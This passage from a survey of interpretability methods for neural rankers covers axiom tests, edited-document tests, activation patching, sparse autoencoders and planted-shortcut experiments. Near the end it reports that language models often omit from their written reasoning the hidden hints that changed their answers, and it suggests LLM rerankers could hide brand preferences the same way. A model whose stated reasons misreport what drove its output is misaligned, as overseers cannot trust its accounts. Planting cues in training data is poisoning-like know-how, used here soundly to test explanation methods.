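*NEAT-IR* (Sukherman, Frenk and colleagues, 2026) explained ColBERT with 26 traditional measurements, including the BM25 score, the share of query words in the passage and the position of the first match. These explained about 28% of the variation in ColBERT's scores on MS MARCO. A model trained to reproduce ColBERT's order reached an NDCG of 0.99, which Sukherman and colleagues call near-perfect. But each query had only five passages, and Kendall's tau was 0.38, which means about 31% of passage pairs were in the wrong order if there were no ties.

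NDCG can be high here even when the order is wrong. If five passages have relevance values of 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12, even the reverse order has an NDCG of 0.89. Sukherman and colleagues compare their result with 0.59 for random ordering, but that figure is for a case where one passage is relevant and the other four are irrelevant. They acknowledge that the small number of passages may have inflated the result and that ColBERT might not calculate any of these measurements internally. None of the 26 measurements refers to a particular word, so this kind of surrogate could not have revealed a preference for Volkswagen or a tolerance for a stray "a".

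## Testing word preferences by editing texts and activations

Researchers usually build an expanded query or a thesaurus from existing rankings, and those rankings may lack the comparison that would reveal a preference. Hofstätter, Zlabinger and Hanbury (2019), in *Neural-IR-Explorer*, describe an example from KNRM, a small neural reranker that compares every query word with every document word and measures how many pairs lie near each of several levels of similarity. The level that covers only identical words rarely decided a document's score. Pairs with a similarity of about 0.9 or 0.7 usually did. Hofstätter and colleagues assume that this is because BM25 had picked the candidates, so every candidate already contained some of the query's words and exact matches no longer distinguished them.

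To measure how much an exact match raises a document's KNRM score, a tester can replace "car" with "automobile" in one of the candidates and score it again. The edit creates a document that BM25 might never have retrieved. It changes only that word, whereas in an ordinary ranking, documents that contain "car" may also be longer or more often about repairs, and either difference could explain why they rank higher.

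### Retrieval axioms

Retrieval axioms are rules for how a sensible ranker should order two documents. Under the simplest, TFC1, if the query is one word and the documents are equally long, the document that contains the word more often should rank higher. Under LNC1, if two documents contain the query's words equally often, the shorter one should rank higher. Under other axioms, a document should rank higher if it contains rarer query words, words related to the query, or query words that are close together.

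Axioms can be used to explain existing rankings. Völske, Bondarenko and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, applied 20 axioms to pairs of documents from the top 1,000 results for each query. Each axiom could favour either document or neither. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the ranker's order from these 20 preferences. They measured its fidelity as the share of new pairs that it put in the same order as the ranker.

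With a separate forest for each query, fidelity was between 0.67 and 0.72 for three older neural rankers on news articles, and 0.59 and 0.61 for two BERT-based rankers on MS MARCO's full-length documents. Shuffled rankings gave less than 0.52. Fidelity was only slightly higher for BM25, at 0.75 on the news articles and 0.64 on MS MARCO, even though BM25 rewards much of what the axioms describe. One reason is that many axioms seldom apply. Even when Völske and colleagues treated documents as equally long if their lengths differed by at most 10%, only about 7% of the pairs of news articles met the condition for the word-count axioms. The forests also did much worse on pairs with similar scores, whose order a small word preference could reverse.

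The axioms that the forest relied on could be misleading too. PL2, an older scoring formula, counts only exact matches. Yet for pairs of articles with very different PL2 scores, two of the three most important axioms were versions of an axiom that rewards related words. Völske and colleagues suggest that documents with many related words also tend to have the word counts that PL2 rewards. Someone who didn't know the formula could have concluded that PL2 takes synonyms into account.

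### Documents made for the test

Text pairs that meet an axiom's conditions rarely occur naturally, but a tester can write them. Lu and colleagues paired "Quebec is a small city in Canada." with the same text followed by "Quebec." If a ranker scores the second text higher for a query about Quebec, the extra word caused the difference.

*ABNIRML* (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) combined three ways of making such comparisons. "Measure and match" compares documents that differ in one measurable property, such as how often they contain the query's words, while others stay the same. "Textual manipulation" changes the text, for example by shuffling its words or adding typing errors. "Dataset transfer" takes pairs of texts from other fields of language research, such as a formal and an informal version of the same content. According to Saha and colleagues, the tests also changed facts,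 for example by replacing New York with Moscow.

When documents matched the query's words equally well, neural rankers were much better than BM25 at telling which was relevant, and larger models had a bigger advantage. This shows that neural rankers use something besides word counts, but not which words or meanings are involved.

It's also unclear what a failed axiom test means. MacAvaney and colleagues cite earlier work in which the traditional axioms did not explain how recent neural rankers behave, and conclude that the field needs new tests. Lu and colleagues suggest that a ranker weighs several principles at once, so testing each axiom separately makes it look less consistent than it is. A ranker may also be right to break an axiom, since the second "Quebec" adds no new information about the city for a reader.

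### Short, early, repeated and literal

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed tests of this kind on dense retrievers in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*. They used Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia articles with human-annotated facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. They turned facts into questions with templates, so "Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich" became "Where was Albert Einstein educated?" They required each question to have a single evidence sentence that named both the subject and the answer, so they could rearrange an article and still know where the answer was.

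Fayyaz and colleagues used DecompX, an explanation method, to help choose what to test. DecompX splits a dense retriever's score into contributions from pairs of query and document words. They used it to examine 60 failed searches and noted a problem with long documents in 33, exact wording in 11, repetition in 6 and position in 2. They then tested each suspected problem on 250 questions, each with a pair of documents that both contained the answer.

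| Preference | Favoured document | Other document |
|---|---|---|
| Short | The evidence sentence alone | The evidence sentence followed by other sentences from the article |
| Early | The evidence sentence comes first | The evidence sentence comes last |
| Repeated | The evidence sentence and two more that name the subject | The evidence sentence and two that don't |
| Literal | The subject's name as in the question | Another name for the same subject |

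They tested six retrievers: COCO-DR, RetroMAE, two versions of Dragon, and Contriever with and without training on MS MARCO. All four preferences appeared. Repetition was the weakest, weaker even than position, which had seemed a minor problem in the 60 failures. The explanations had suggested the right preferences to test but were a poor guide to their relative strength.

The strengths here are paired t-statistics, calculated as

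$$t=\frac{\bar d}{\sigma/\sqrt n}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference in score between the two documents, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those differences and $n$ is the number of pairs. With 250 pairs, anything above 1.97 is significant at the 5% level. For a question with the short form of a name, such as "Seyhun", Contriever with MS MARCO training preferred a document with the same form to one with the long form, "Houshang Seyhoun", with a *t* of 14.37. The average difference was therefore 14.37/√250 = 0.91 standard deviations. If the differences followed a bell curve, the matching name would win in about 82% of pairs. But *t* doesn't show how many places a document would move in a real search.

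Whether these preferences are biases is debatable. LNC1 requires preferring the shorter of two documents with the same matches, and TFC1 is based on rewarding repeated query words. BM25 does both by design. The two extra sentences that name the subject also make the document more relevant to it, and a page about "Seyhun" is slightly more reliable evidence about Seyhun than a page about someone with a similar name. Such preferences become harmful when they affect the ranking more than whether a document answers the query.

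Fayyaz and colleagues therefore tested the effect of the answer separately. Both documents opened with a sentence about the subject, but only one of these sentences contained the answer. The Dragon retrievers showed the clearest preference for the document with the answer, while Contriever without MS MARCO training preferred the other document on average. The paper's abstract overstates this result when it describes retrievers as ignoring the answer's presence, because most could detect the answer when the documents were otherwise similar.

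### When the preferences work against the answer

The final test combined the preferences. One document, the foil, contained the subject's name twice and then a sentence that named the subject but not the answer. For the question of who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the foil was the title written twice, followed by a statement that the game received mixed reviews. The other document contained the evidence sentence, with the same four sentences about a town in Nigeria before and after it.

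The document with the answer ranked above the foil in only 0.4% of pairs for RetroMAE and for Contriever without MS MARCO training. The best of the original six models, COCO-DR, reached 2.4%. Two further models did little better, with 7.6% for ColBERT and 8.0% for ReasonIR-8B, a larger retriever trained for questions that need reasoning. Fayyaz and colleagues then added a sentence with a wrong answer to the foil. Five of the six dense retrievers ranked this foil higher every time, and language models that relied on it answered worse than they did with no document.

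Few real documents look like either text. Eight of the nine sentences in the document with the answer are about something else, and a dense retriever has to represent all nine with one vector. The foil is about the right game. BM25, which the test did not include, would probably rank the foil higher too, because it contains the name three times in a few words. The result shows that a retriever can rank a useless document above one with the answer. But the two texts differ in length, repetition, position and topic, so the result can't show how much each contributed.

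In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark to test whether rewording the query would help. They had a language model rewrite each question, then repeated the four separate tests, with 200 pairs each, on five of the same retrievers and ColBERT. The average size of *t* fell 54%, from 8.72 to 4.02. In the combined test, however, rewording had almost no effect. The document with the answer still never won for RetroMAE, and its share of wins for COCO-DR rose only from 2.0% to 3.6%.

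A preference can stay just as strong while its *t* falls. If the average difference is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1, 200 pairs give a *t* of 7.1. If rewording doubles the standard deviation without changing the average, *t* drops to 3.5. Goyal and colleagues believe something like this happened. After the rewording, scores followed the position of the answer and the repetition of query words more closely, although *t* had fallen for both.

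Searching with an imaginary answer passage written by the language model, instead of with the question, worked better in the combined test, raising COCO-DR's share from 2.0% to 20.0%. The share reached 26.0% when the language model had first trained on the article the test documents came from, but that training also showed it the answer. Even then, COCO-DR chose the foil about three times out of four.

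### Machine-written text

Some tests replace the whole text. Cocktail, a 2024 benchmark, pairs human-written passages from existing collections with versions written by language models. Neural retrievers can prefer the machine-written version even when the meaning is similar, a tendency known as source bias. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that rankers based on word matching have less consistent preferences.

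Both versions have about the same content, so relevance doesn't easily justify the preference unless the rewriting made the passage clearer. One proposed cause is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, and retrievers may favour that. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also lists the similar architectures of retrievers and language models, and a mismatch between human-written and machine-written text. The paper's own explanation is that retrievers learn surface features as shortcuts because these features help predict the relevance labels in the training data. Rewriting changes many words at once, so comparing the two versions can't distinguish between these causes. A tester could separate them better by changing one feature at a time, for instance by replacing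 a single word with a more predictable synonym.

### Patching activations

An edited text shows that a word changed the score, but not which part of the network produced the change. Activation patching looks for that part by copying values from one run of the network into another. Parry, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MechIR*, a software package for applying the technique to rankers, describe three runs. With the two texts about Quebec and invented scores, they would be:

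1. Run the ranker on the shorter text, with a filler token where the extra word would go so that both texts have the same length. It scores 3.0.
2. Run it on the text with the extra "Quebec" and store the output of every attention head. It scores 4.0.
3. Run it on the shorter text again, but replace one head's output with the stored one. If the score rises to 3.4, that output can produce 40% of the difference.

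Repeating the third run for every head shows where the extra word matters. The percentages needn't add up to 100, because heads affect one another.

Suppose the head in the third run is in the fourth layer. Its output might affect the score directly or through heads in later layers, and path patching can test one route at a time. The tester runs the shorter text with the fourth-layer head's stored output and keeps everything else at its original values, except one head in the tenth layer, whose output the tester records. In a final run on the shorter text, the tester inserts only this recorded output. If the score rises from 3.0 to 3.3, the route through the tenth-layer head can produce 0.3 of the original 0.4 increase.

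*Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024) used activation patching to find attention heads in a dense retriever that carry information about how often a query word occurs. A dense retriever encodes the document without seeing the query, so it must store this information in advance. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) also found a group of heads for another axiom, under which each further occurrence of a word should add less to the score, as it does in BM25. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025) confirmed with Spanish and Chinese data that the network stores word counts at the positions where the word occurs. It found only marginal evidence that the signal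 is stronger near the start of a document.

Parry and colleagues added query words to passages from a sample of 1,000. In a dense retriever, the effect was spread over many attention heads, and no single head responded strongly. Several heads responded consistently in a cross-encoder, most of them in the last layers, but Parry and colleagues don't report what share of the score change these heads account for together. The dense retriever result differs from that of Chen and colleagues, who found a few key heads. The difference could come from the model, the passages or the way the word was added. In the follow-up with Spanish and Chinese data, adding the word at the end of the document gave the clearest results.

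### A BM25-like circuit

Lu and colleagues give the fullest account of how a ranker handles matching words. Their linear formula for a MiniLM cross-encoder correlated well with the model's scores but ranked documents worse than BM25. They found the formula's parts by path patching, working backwards from the score. They started with 10,000 query-document pairs and added either a query word, such as "Quebec", or a related word, such as "Toronto".

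The same four heads near the end of the network had the largest direct effect for both identical and related words, each raising the score by more than 30% when patched. Three of them draw mostly on the rarer words in the query, and the fourth draws on the common ones. All four receive information from the 13 heads that compare words, partly through two intermediate heads that spread information about the rarest query words to the other query words.

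To test the 13 comparing heads, Lu and colleagues replaced their outputs with averages, so that the heads no longer responded to the particular text. The average score fell from 5.1 to −4.4 for documents with an added query word, and from −2.0 to −4.6 for documents with an added related word. The heads clearly matter, but some of the fall may reflect general damage to the network, because Lu and colleagues don't report what happens when 13 other heads get the same treatment. If both averages cover the same documents, an exact match was worth about seven points more than a related word before the replacement, even though the network processes both by the same route.

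The experiments also show why attention weights alone are a poor explanation. When Lu and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to a document, the heads' attention to its words increased, whether or not the words matched the query, but the document's score fell.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues changed one query word's value along the direction for word rarity in the network's table of word vectors. They then scored a document that repeated only that word, such as "computer computer computer" for the query "computer science department number". Making the word look rarer generally raised the score, and making it look more common lowered it, although the trend reversed slightly over part of the range. This suggests a way to weaken an unwanted preference without retraining. However, changing the word's vector would affect every query and document that contains the word. A document of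 three identical words also gives little idea of what would happen in ordinary text.

None of these experiments compared two words that should count equally. If the vector for "ford" is closer to "car" than the vector for "honda" is, the comparing heads might register a stronger match for "ford", which would explain a preference between the brands. Swapping the names in a sentence and patching those 13 heads would test this. Even a positive result would show how the cross-encoder produces the preference, but not which stage of training it came from.

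Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. The same patching result can fit several accounts of what a head does, and the result can depend on how the tester alters the text and measures the effect. Removing a head can also understate its importance, because later parts of the network may partly compensate. Lu and colleagues went further than most by proposing and testing a specific calculation, but they left out the network's other main component, the feed-forward layers, which transform each word's vector separately between attention steps.

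### Sparse autoencoders

Attention heads take part in many calculations, and the individual numbers in a dense retriever's vectors have no readable meaning. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite such a vector as a short list of features that a person can name. An encoder turns the vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of non-negative feature strengths, and a decoder tries to rebuild the vector from them. In the form that *Latent Terms* (2026) gives, training minimises

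$$L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt vector. The first part penalises errors in rebuilding, and the second pushes most strengths to zero. A common variant drops the second part and allows only a fixed number of active features.

Researchers have begun to apply this method to dense retrievers. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) measures how accurately the features rebuild the vectors and how well the rebuilt vectors still retrieve MS MARCO passages. *Xetrieval* (2026) trains one set of features on both queries and documents, then has a language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it most. *Latent Terms* goes furthest in comparing features to words. It argues that dense retrievers contain an easily extracted vocabulary of features that BM25 can use directly, and that, as with words in ordinary language, a few of these features are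 common and many are rare.

For a retriever that scores documents with a dot product, the features also divide up the score. Each rebuilt vector is a sum of feature directions multiplied by their strengths, plus a constant vector. Leaving the constant aside, the score is approximately

$$\sum_i\sum_j z_i^{q}\,z_j^{d}\,(w_i\cdot w_j)$$

where $z_i^q$ and $z_j^d$ are the strengths of features *i* and *j* in the query and the document, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the features' directions. Suppose that a feature described as "car brands" has a direction of length 1 and a strength of 2 in the query. If its strength is 3.0 in a page about Fords and 2.8 in the same page with "honda" instead, it adds 6.0 to one score and 5.6 to the other. The description "car brands" would fit both pages and hide the difference. To see the preference, someone has to compare the strengths on an edited pair.

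In their survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) write that a description based only on the texts that activate a feature most is weak evidence of what the feature means. A better test is whether the description predicts the feature's activity on new texts, including difficult ones that almost fit. They also cite experiments in which some measures of interpretability gave similar results for trained networks and for networks with random parameters. An inactive feature doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a more specialised feature may have taken it over. For example, a "car brands" feature could stay inactive for "ford" if another feature covers Ford alone.

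Editing a feature is a stronger test, provided the tester changes only that feature. Rebuilding the vector without "car brands" also removes everything the autoencoder failed to capture, which can itself change the score. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend subtracting only the feature's contribution from the original vector, which keeps this leftover part. They mention one practical use in retrieval, a method called LangSAE that removes features representing a text's language to improve multilingual search.

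Even a careful edit can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which patching a direction changed a language model's answer through a route the model had not used before the edit. The direction combined a part that tracked the concept but had no effect on the output with a part that affected the output but was normally inactive. An edit can also fail to reveal information that a network uses if the network stores it twice. If two features both carry "ford", removing one may leave the score unchanged even though the retriever uses both.

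## Whether explanations expose a bias nobody suspected

Someone who swaps "ford" for "honda" already suspects that a ranker favours some car brands. The swap can confirm that suspicion, but it can't reveal a preference nobody thought to test. Explanation methods may be good at confirming biases but poor at discovering them. Suppose a cross-encoder favours passages that contain "certified". A tester who suspects this can look up that word's weight in a hundred explanations. Without the suspicion, the tester sees a hundred lists of ten words, and "certified" may appear in six of them, among several hundred other words that mostly look sensible.

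To measure how well explanations expose unsuspected biases, researchers need to know which biases the model has. Nobody knows this for an ordinary model, so they plant a bias by training a model on data with a false cue, then check whether the explanations point to that cue. In the strictest version of this test, the people who read the explanations don't know what the cue is, or even that there is one.

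### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues set out the procedure for text classifiers in Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. It has five main steps:

1. Choose a cue and a rule, such as "a review with this token is positive".
2. Add training examples that contain the cue and have the label that the rule prescribes.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
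4. Check that only the first model follows the cue.
5. Explain the first model's outputs and see whether the cue gets the highest weight.

The cues were invented tokens that didn't occur in the original texts. Under one rule, a single token decided the label; under another, that token counted only if a second one was also present; and under the third, the order of two tokens decided. On test texts where only the cue predicted the label, every model trained on mixed data was at least 99.7% accurate, while the models trained on the original data were right half the time, no better than guessing. On ordinary test texts, the cue lowered the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, so the usual evaluation would not have exposed their reliance on it.

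Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. The table shows the results on long film reviews. Precision is the share of the cue's tokens that a method ranked first, if the cue is a single token, or in the first two places, if it is a pair.

| Method | BERT: single / in context / ordered | LSTM: single / in context / ordered |
|---|---|---|
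| Gradient length | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.79 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 |

Gradient length measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in a word's vector. Gradient times input multiplies that response by the vector. Integrated gradients averages the response over a series of steps from a neutral text to the real one. For BERT, replacing one kind of filler token with another in the neutral text lowered the precision of integrated gradients on the single-token cue from 0.99 to 0.28.

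The simple gradient length works best for BERT, which is encouraging for anyone who has access to a cross-encoder's parameters. But it did poorly on the LSTM's two-token cues, so a method that passes the test on one network may fail on another. The test is also easier than real discovery, because the cue determines the label and the scoring uses the number of tokens in the cue, which a reader wouldn't know. Even a precision of 1 doesn't mean the reader would understand the rule. When the cue is an ordered pair, the same two tokens stand out in both positive and negative reviews, and the weights don't show that their order matters.

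A model can also ignore a planted cue if the original text already predicts the label well. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, ruled this out by assigning labels at random before adding the cue. In 12,000 beer reviews, they replaced every article with "the" if the random label was positive and with "a" if it was negative. A classifier could then do better than chance only by using the articles, and theirs was over 97% accurate. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the total attention weight, or 10.3% on average over eleven training runs. Someone using attention as an explanation would have had almost no reason to suspect the articles.

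Zhou and colleagues also altered photographs of birds, such as by adding a watermark or blurring part of the image. SHAP, the best of five explanation methods, gave the altered regions 69% of the credit. Those regions covered 40% of the image on average and should have received nearly all the credit. A watermark's presence was often easier to detect than its absence, even when the classifier used both. Before any real investigation, Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" in which researchers train a model that must use a known feature and check that the chosen explanation method finds it.

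### Actors' names

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) used a more natural cue, an actor's name. Its data set, ActorCorr, consists of excerpts from film reviews in which one actor's name can be replaced with another. In the training data, one name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned the shortcut even though only about 70 of the 24,862 training reviews, or 0.3%, contained a planted name. Its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the "negative" actor's name. On negative reviews, it fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" actor's name. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier got every review with the opposing name wrong.

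Activation patching showed that a few attention heads in late layers attended to the name and shifted the output towards a label. Eshuijs and colleagues used this finding to build an explanation method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It selects the heads whose output clearly favours one label. For each word, it multiplies each selected head's attention to the word by how far the information copied from that word would shift the output, then adds the results across heads. If a head gives half its attention to "Smith" and the copied information favours "negative" by 4 points, "Smith" gets 2 points towards "negative" from that head.

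They compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients on 1,000 positive reviews, each once with the "negative" actor and once with a random name. HTA and LIME were about equally likely to score a planted name above a random one, and both beat integrated gradients. HTA produced the largest gap between the average scores of planted and random names, relative to their spread. It also needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. Switching off the heads that HTA selects reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6, which supports the claim that the classifier used those heads.

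However, the comparison looked only at the names' scores, so it doesn't show whether a reader who saw every word's score would have picked out the names. Someone who already suspects actors' names can swap them and count the errors, which is how Eshuijs and colleagues first measured the shortcut. HTA may also credit the wrong word, because a network can gather information about a whole sentence at its final full stop.

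### Readers who don't know the cue

The most direct test of whether explanations expose an unsuspected bias used image classifiers. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They gave the images of one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They called a model faulty if adding the same cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

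For the tag, they compared each explanation with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity on which values above 0.75 are high and values from 0.2 to 0.4 are weak. On tagged hand X-rays, the faulty model's explanations scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. But the explanations of the normal model, which ignored the tag, still scored above the weak range, between 0.46 and 0.61. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored higher for the normal model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71), so a tester who relied on it would have identified the wrong model as faulty.

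Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two models' explanations of images without the tag, which may be all a tester has if nobody knows that the tag matters. They conclude that these explanations give no warning. Their figures are less clear, because the two models' explanations of hand X-rays did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (2023) has a useful control for this kind of comparison. The explanations of two clean image classifiers differed by 7.5 on one measure, while those of a clean classifier and one with a shortcut differed by 15.9. So a tester with a clean model for comparison might notice that something is wrong, but outsiders who test a commercial ranker don't have a clean version of it.

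In the second part of the study, 200 people used explanations to decide whether to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some of them knew about the possible cues and the others didn't. The explanations were of three types: a heat map of important pixels, a list of the training images with the most influence on the output, and TCAV scores, which measure how much a model depends on a concept that the user defines. The median ratings for the faulty classifier were:

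| Explanation | Not told about the cues | Told about the cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only the people who knew about the cues and used TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. The explanations made uninformed participants more cautious, lowering their median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale. Uninformed participants who saw the influential training images also gave the normal classifier a 3, so the images didn't help them distinguish it from the faulty one. Doubting a classifier is also easier than naming the cue it relies on.

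Such studies can still be too optimistic, because researchers often show participants only examples that contain the cue. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) removed every negative review containing "movie" from a set of film reviews. A BERT classifier trained on the rest was right only 47.5% of the time on test reviews with the word. Integrated gradients clearly highlighted "movie" in some of these reviews, but fewer than 3.3% of all reviews contained it. At 3.3%, someone who reads 20 randomly chosen explanations has a 49% chance of seeing at least one that contains "movie", and needs to read 90 for a 95% chance. For a name that occurs in 0.3% of reviews, a 95% chance requires about 1,000 explanations. Seeing "movie" once may not make a reader suspect a bias either, because the word is unsurprising in a film review.

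### From classifiers to rankers

The argument that these results apply to rankers has four premises:

1. Researchers explain rankers with the same methods.
2. Rankers are the same kind of network.
3. A ranker's word preferences resemble planted cues.
4. People can read explanations of rankers about as well as explanations of classifiers.

The methods overlap heavily, since EXS and LIRME adapt LIME, and RankSHAP and RankingSHAP adapt SHAP. But none of these classifier tests included an expanded query or a thesaurus of word pairs, so they provide little evidence about either.

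Some neural rankers also resemble text classifiers. monoBERT is a BERT classifier with the labels "relevant" and "non-relevant", so results for BERT classifiers should apply to it better than to any other ranker. It is less certain that they apply to a dense retriever, because it never reads the query and the document together. Bastings and colleagues found differences between BERT and the LSTM, which is a reason not to assume that a method will work equally well on both kinds of ranker.

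The weakest premise is that word preferences resemble planted cues. Most of the planted cues had the same effect in every text, but a ranker reads both a query and a document, and a word in the document may matter only for some queries. If a ranker lowers the scores of documents that mention recent years only when the query contains "when", an explanation that lists document words omits the query condition. Planted cues also tend to dominate the output, while a word preference may add half a point to a score that depends mostly on other things. And scores are relative, so if every document on a results page contains "certified", an explanation of the page's order should leave that word out. These differences mostly make discovery harder, so the classifier tests probably overstate how well the same methods would expose an unknown bias in a ranker.

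Comparing whole lists may help in some cases. The job-candidate program in *RankingSHAP* also multiplies the score by 0.7 for anyone who attended a certain university. In one list, the otherwise best candidate came from that university, and RankingSHAP gave the university feature more weight than in an ordinary list. SHAP applied to individual scores did not, nor did a greedy method that picks the two most useful features. But RankingSHAP also gave the feature more weight when candidates came from universities with different grading scales, where the program needs the university to interpret the grades. The weight alone doesn't show whether the program used the university unfairly or reasonably, and the researchers knew only because they had written the program.

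Biases may also be easier to notice in explanations of rankers. Topics change from query to query, so a word that recurs regardless of topic should stand out, as "Wikipedia" did when Lyu and Anand compared MULTIPLEX explanations. In a set of film reviews, by contrast, a reader would expect "movie" in every text.

### A planted shortcut in a ranker

One published experiment comes close to testing whether explanations can reveal an unsuspected bias in a ranker. *Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking* (2021) added the sentence "THIS IS A BUG" to the start of every relevant MS MARCO document, in both the training and the test data. In the paper's ranker, a selector picks a few sentences from each document, and a second network scores the document from those sentences alone. After training on the altered data, the ranker put a relevant document first for every test query. In nearly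 all relevant documents, the selector gave the planted sentence the highest score.

That shows the selected sentences can expose a very strong cue. But the selector is part of the ranker, so the explanation isn't post-hoc. The researchers also knew what to look for, and anyone who read a few of the documents would have noticed the sentence without an explanation. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people can find a planted cue in a ranker's post-hoc explanations without being told about it.

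Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run on MS MARCO. One researcher could secretly draw a word, such as "certified", from a list of 1,000 moderately common ones and remove every non-relevant passage containing it from the training data, much as Idahl and colleagues removed negative reviews containing "movie". The remaining passages would still be ordinary English. That researcher would take no further part. A second researcher would train one cross-encoder on the altered data and another on the original, then insert "certified" into 500 passages to check that only the first cross-encoder scores them higher as a result.

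Readers would then see explanations of one of the two rankers for 100 randomly chosen queries and pick up to ten words they suspect from the 1,000. A control group would see only the ranked passages. Guessing would find the word 1% of the time. Suppose 30% of readers name "certified" after seeing explanations of the altered ranker, compared with 4% of those who see explanations of the clean one and 5% of those who see only the altered ranker's results. The explanations would then have helped people discover the bias. Repeating the experiment with weaker cues would show how strong a preference must be before anyone notices it. Other versions could plant a word that matters only for some queries, or a cue that isn't a word.

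### Biases that are not words

A list of words can't directly show a preference for short documents. Suppose a ranker lowers a passage's score by 0.01 for each word, whatever the word is. In a passage of 200 words, the penalty is 2 points, enough to decide many rankings. A method that deletes words will subtract the same 0.01 from the weight of each one, so the penalty won't make any word stand out. If the method replaces words with a filler token to keep the length constant, the penalty won't affect the weights.

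The position of the answer causes a similar problem. A ranker might score a passage 5.0 with the answer in the first sentence and 4.2 with the same sentences in reverse order. Both versions contain the same words, so a surrogate that only counts words has to give them the same score. One of the three simple rankers in MULTIPLEX takes position into account, but MULTIPLEX still gives the reader a list of words.

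Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, describe two further types of bias. A model with overlap bias relies on words that a question and a passage share instead of working out whether the passage answers the question. For "bicycle chain rust", an explanation of such a ranker would list "chain" and "rust", and for the next query it would list that query's words. Each list would make the ranker look sensible. Fayyaz and colleagues' tests of short, early, repeated and literal matches exposed such habits because they edited whole documents. A model with style bias responds to how a text is written, which may affect nearly every word a little.

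Bastings and colleagues accept this limit and restrict their test to cues made of words. They doubt that a person could find even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted texts. Explanations based on retrieval axioms can express length and the distance between words, but only because someone thought of those properties and wrote an axiom for each.

### The reasons that rerankers write out

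A language model that reranks passages can also explain its rankings in writing, and these explanations can mention any factor, including length and style. They help to discover biases only if they mention what actually influenced the ranking. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a study of language models that judge summaries, reviews earlier experiments in which hidden hints changed a model's answers. The models often left the hints out of their written reasoning, and more recent reasoning models also seldom mentioned them. Reranking is similar to judging, so a reranker could also fail to mention that a brand name moved a passage up the list.

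Rerankers can rank well without writing out their reasons. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (Jedidi, 2025) compared rerankers with and without written reasoning under identical training conditions. Those without it generally did better, and the reasoning reranker improved when its reasoning was switched off. The reasoning pushes scores towards the extremes and makes it harder for the reranker to recognise partly relevant passages. Jedidi didn't test whether the reasoning identifies the words that influence the reranker's scores.

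Reasons can also match a ranking perfectly yet apparently be less accurate than reasons that match it less closely. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) compares two language models that rerank recommended items. For 100 users, it compares the order in which the reasons first mentioned the items with the final ranking. The average Kendall's tau was 0.983 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 1.0 for a smaller model trained for the task. Another language model then judged which model's reasons described the items more accurately. It chose Gemini's for 66 users and the smaller model's for none, and called 21 ties.

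None of these studies tests whether a reranker's reasons mention the cues that change its ranking. A tester could swap "ford" and "honda" in passages, select the cases where the swap reverses the order of two results, and count how often the reasons mention a brand. If they mention one in only 6 of 120 such cases, they disclose the cue 5% of the time. A mention wouldn't prove that the reason was accurate, because a reranker may name the brand just to describe the passage.

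### Surprises, and what they cost to check

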